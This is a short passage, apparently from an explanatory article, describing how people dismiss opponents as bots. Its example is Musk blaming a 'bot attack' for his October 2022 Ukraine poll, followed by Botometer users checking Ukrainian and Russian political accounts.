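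People can also dismiss a whole group by calling its members bots. In October 2022, when votes in Musk's poll on a peace plan for Ukraine turned against his proposal, he blamed a "bot attack". Later that month, as he again argued publicly with Ukrainian officials, Botometer's users checked a cluster of Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts. These included the account of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, who had publicly opposed the plan.
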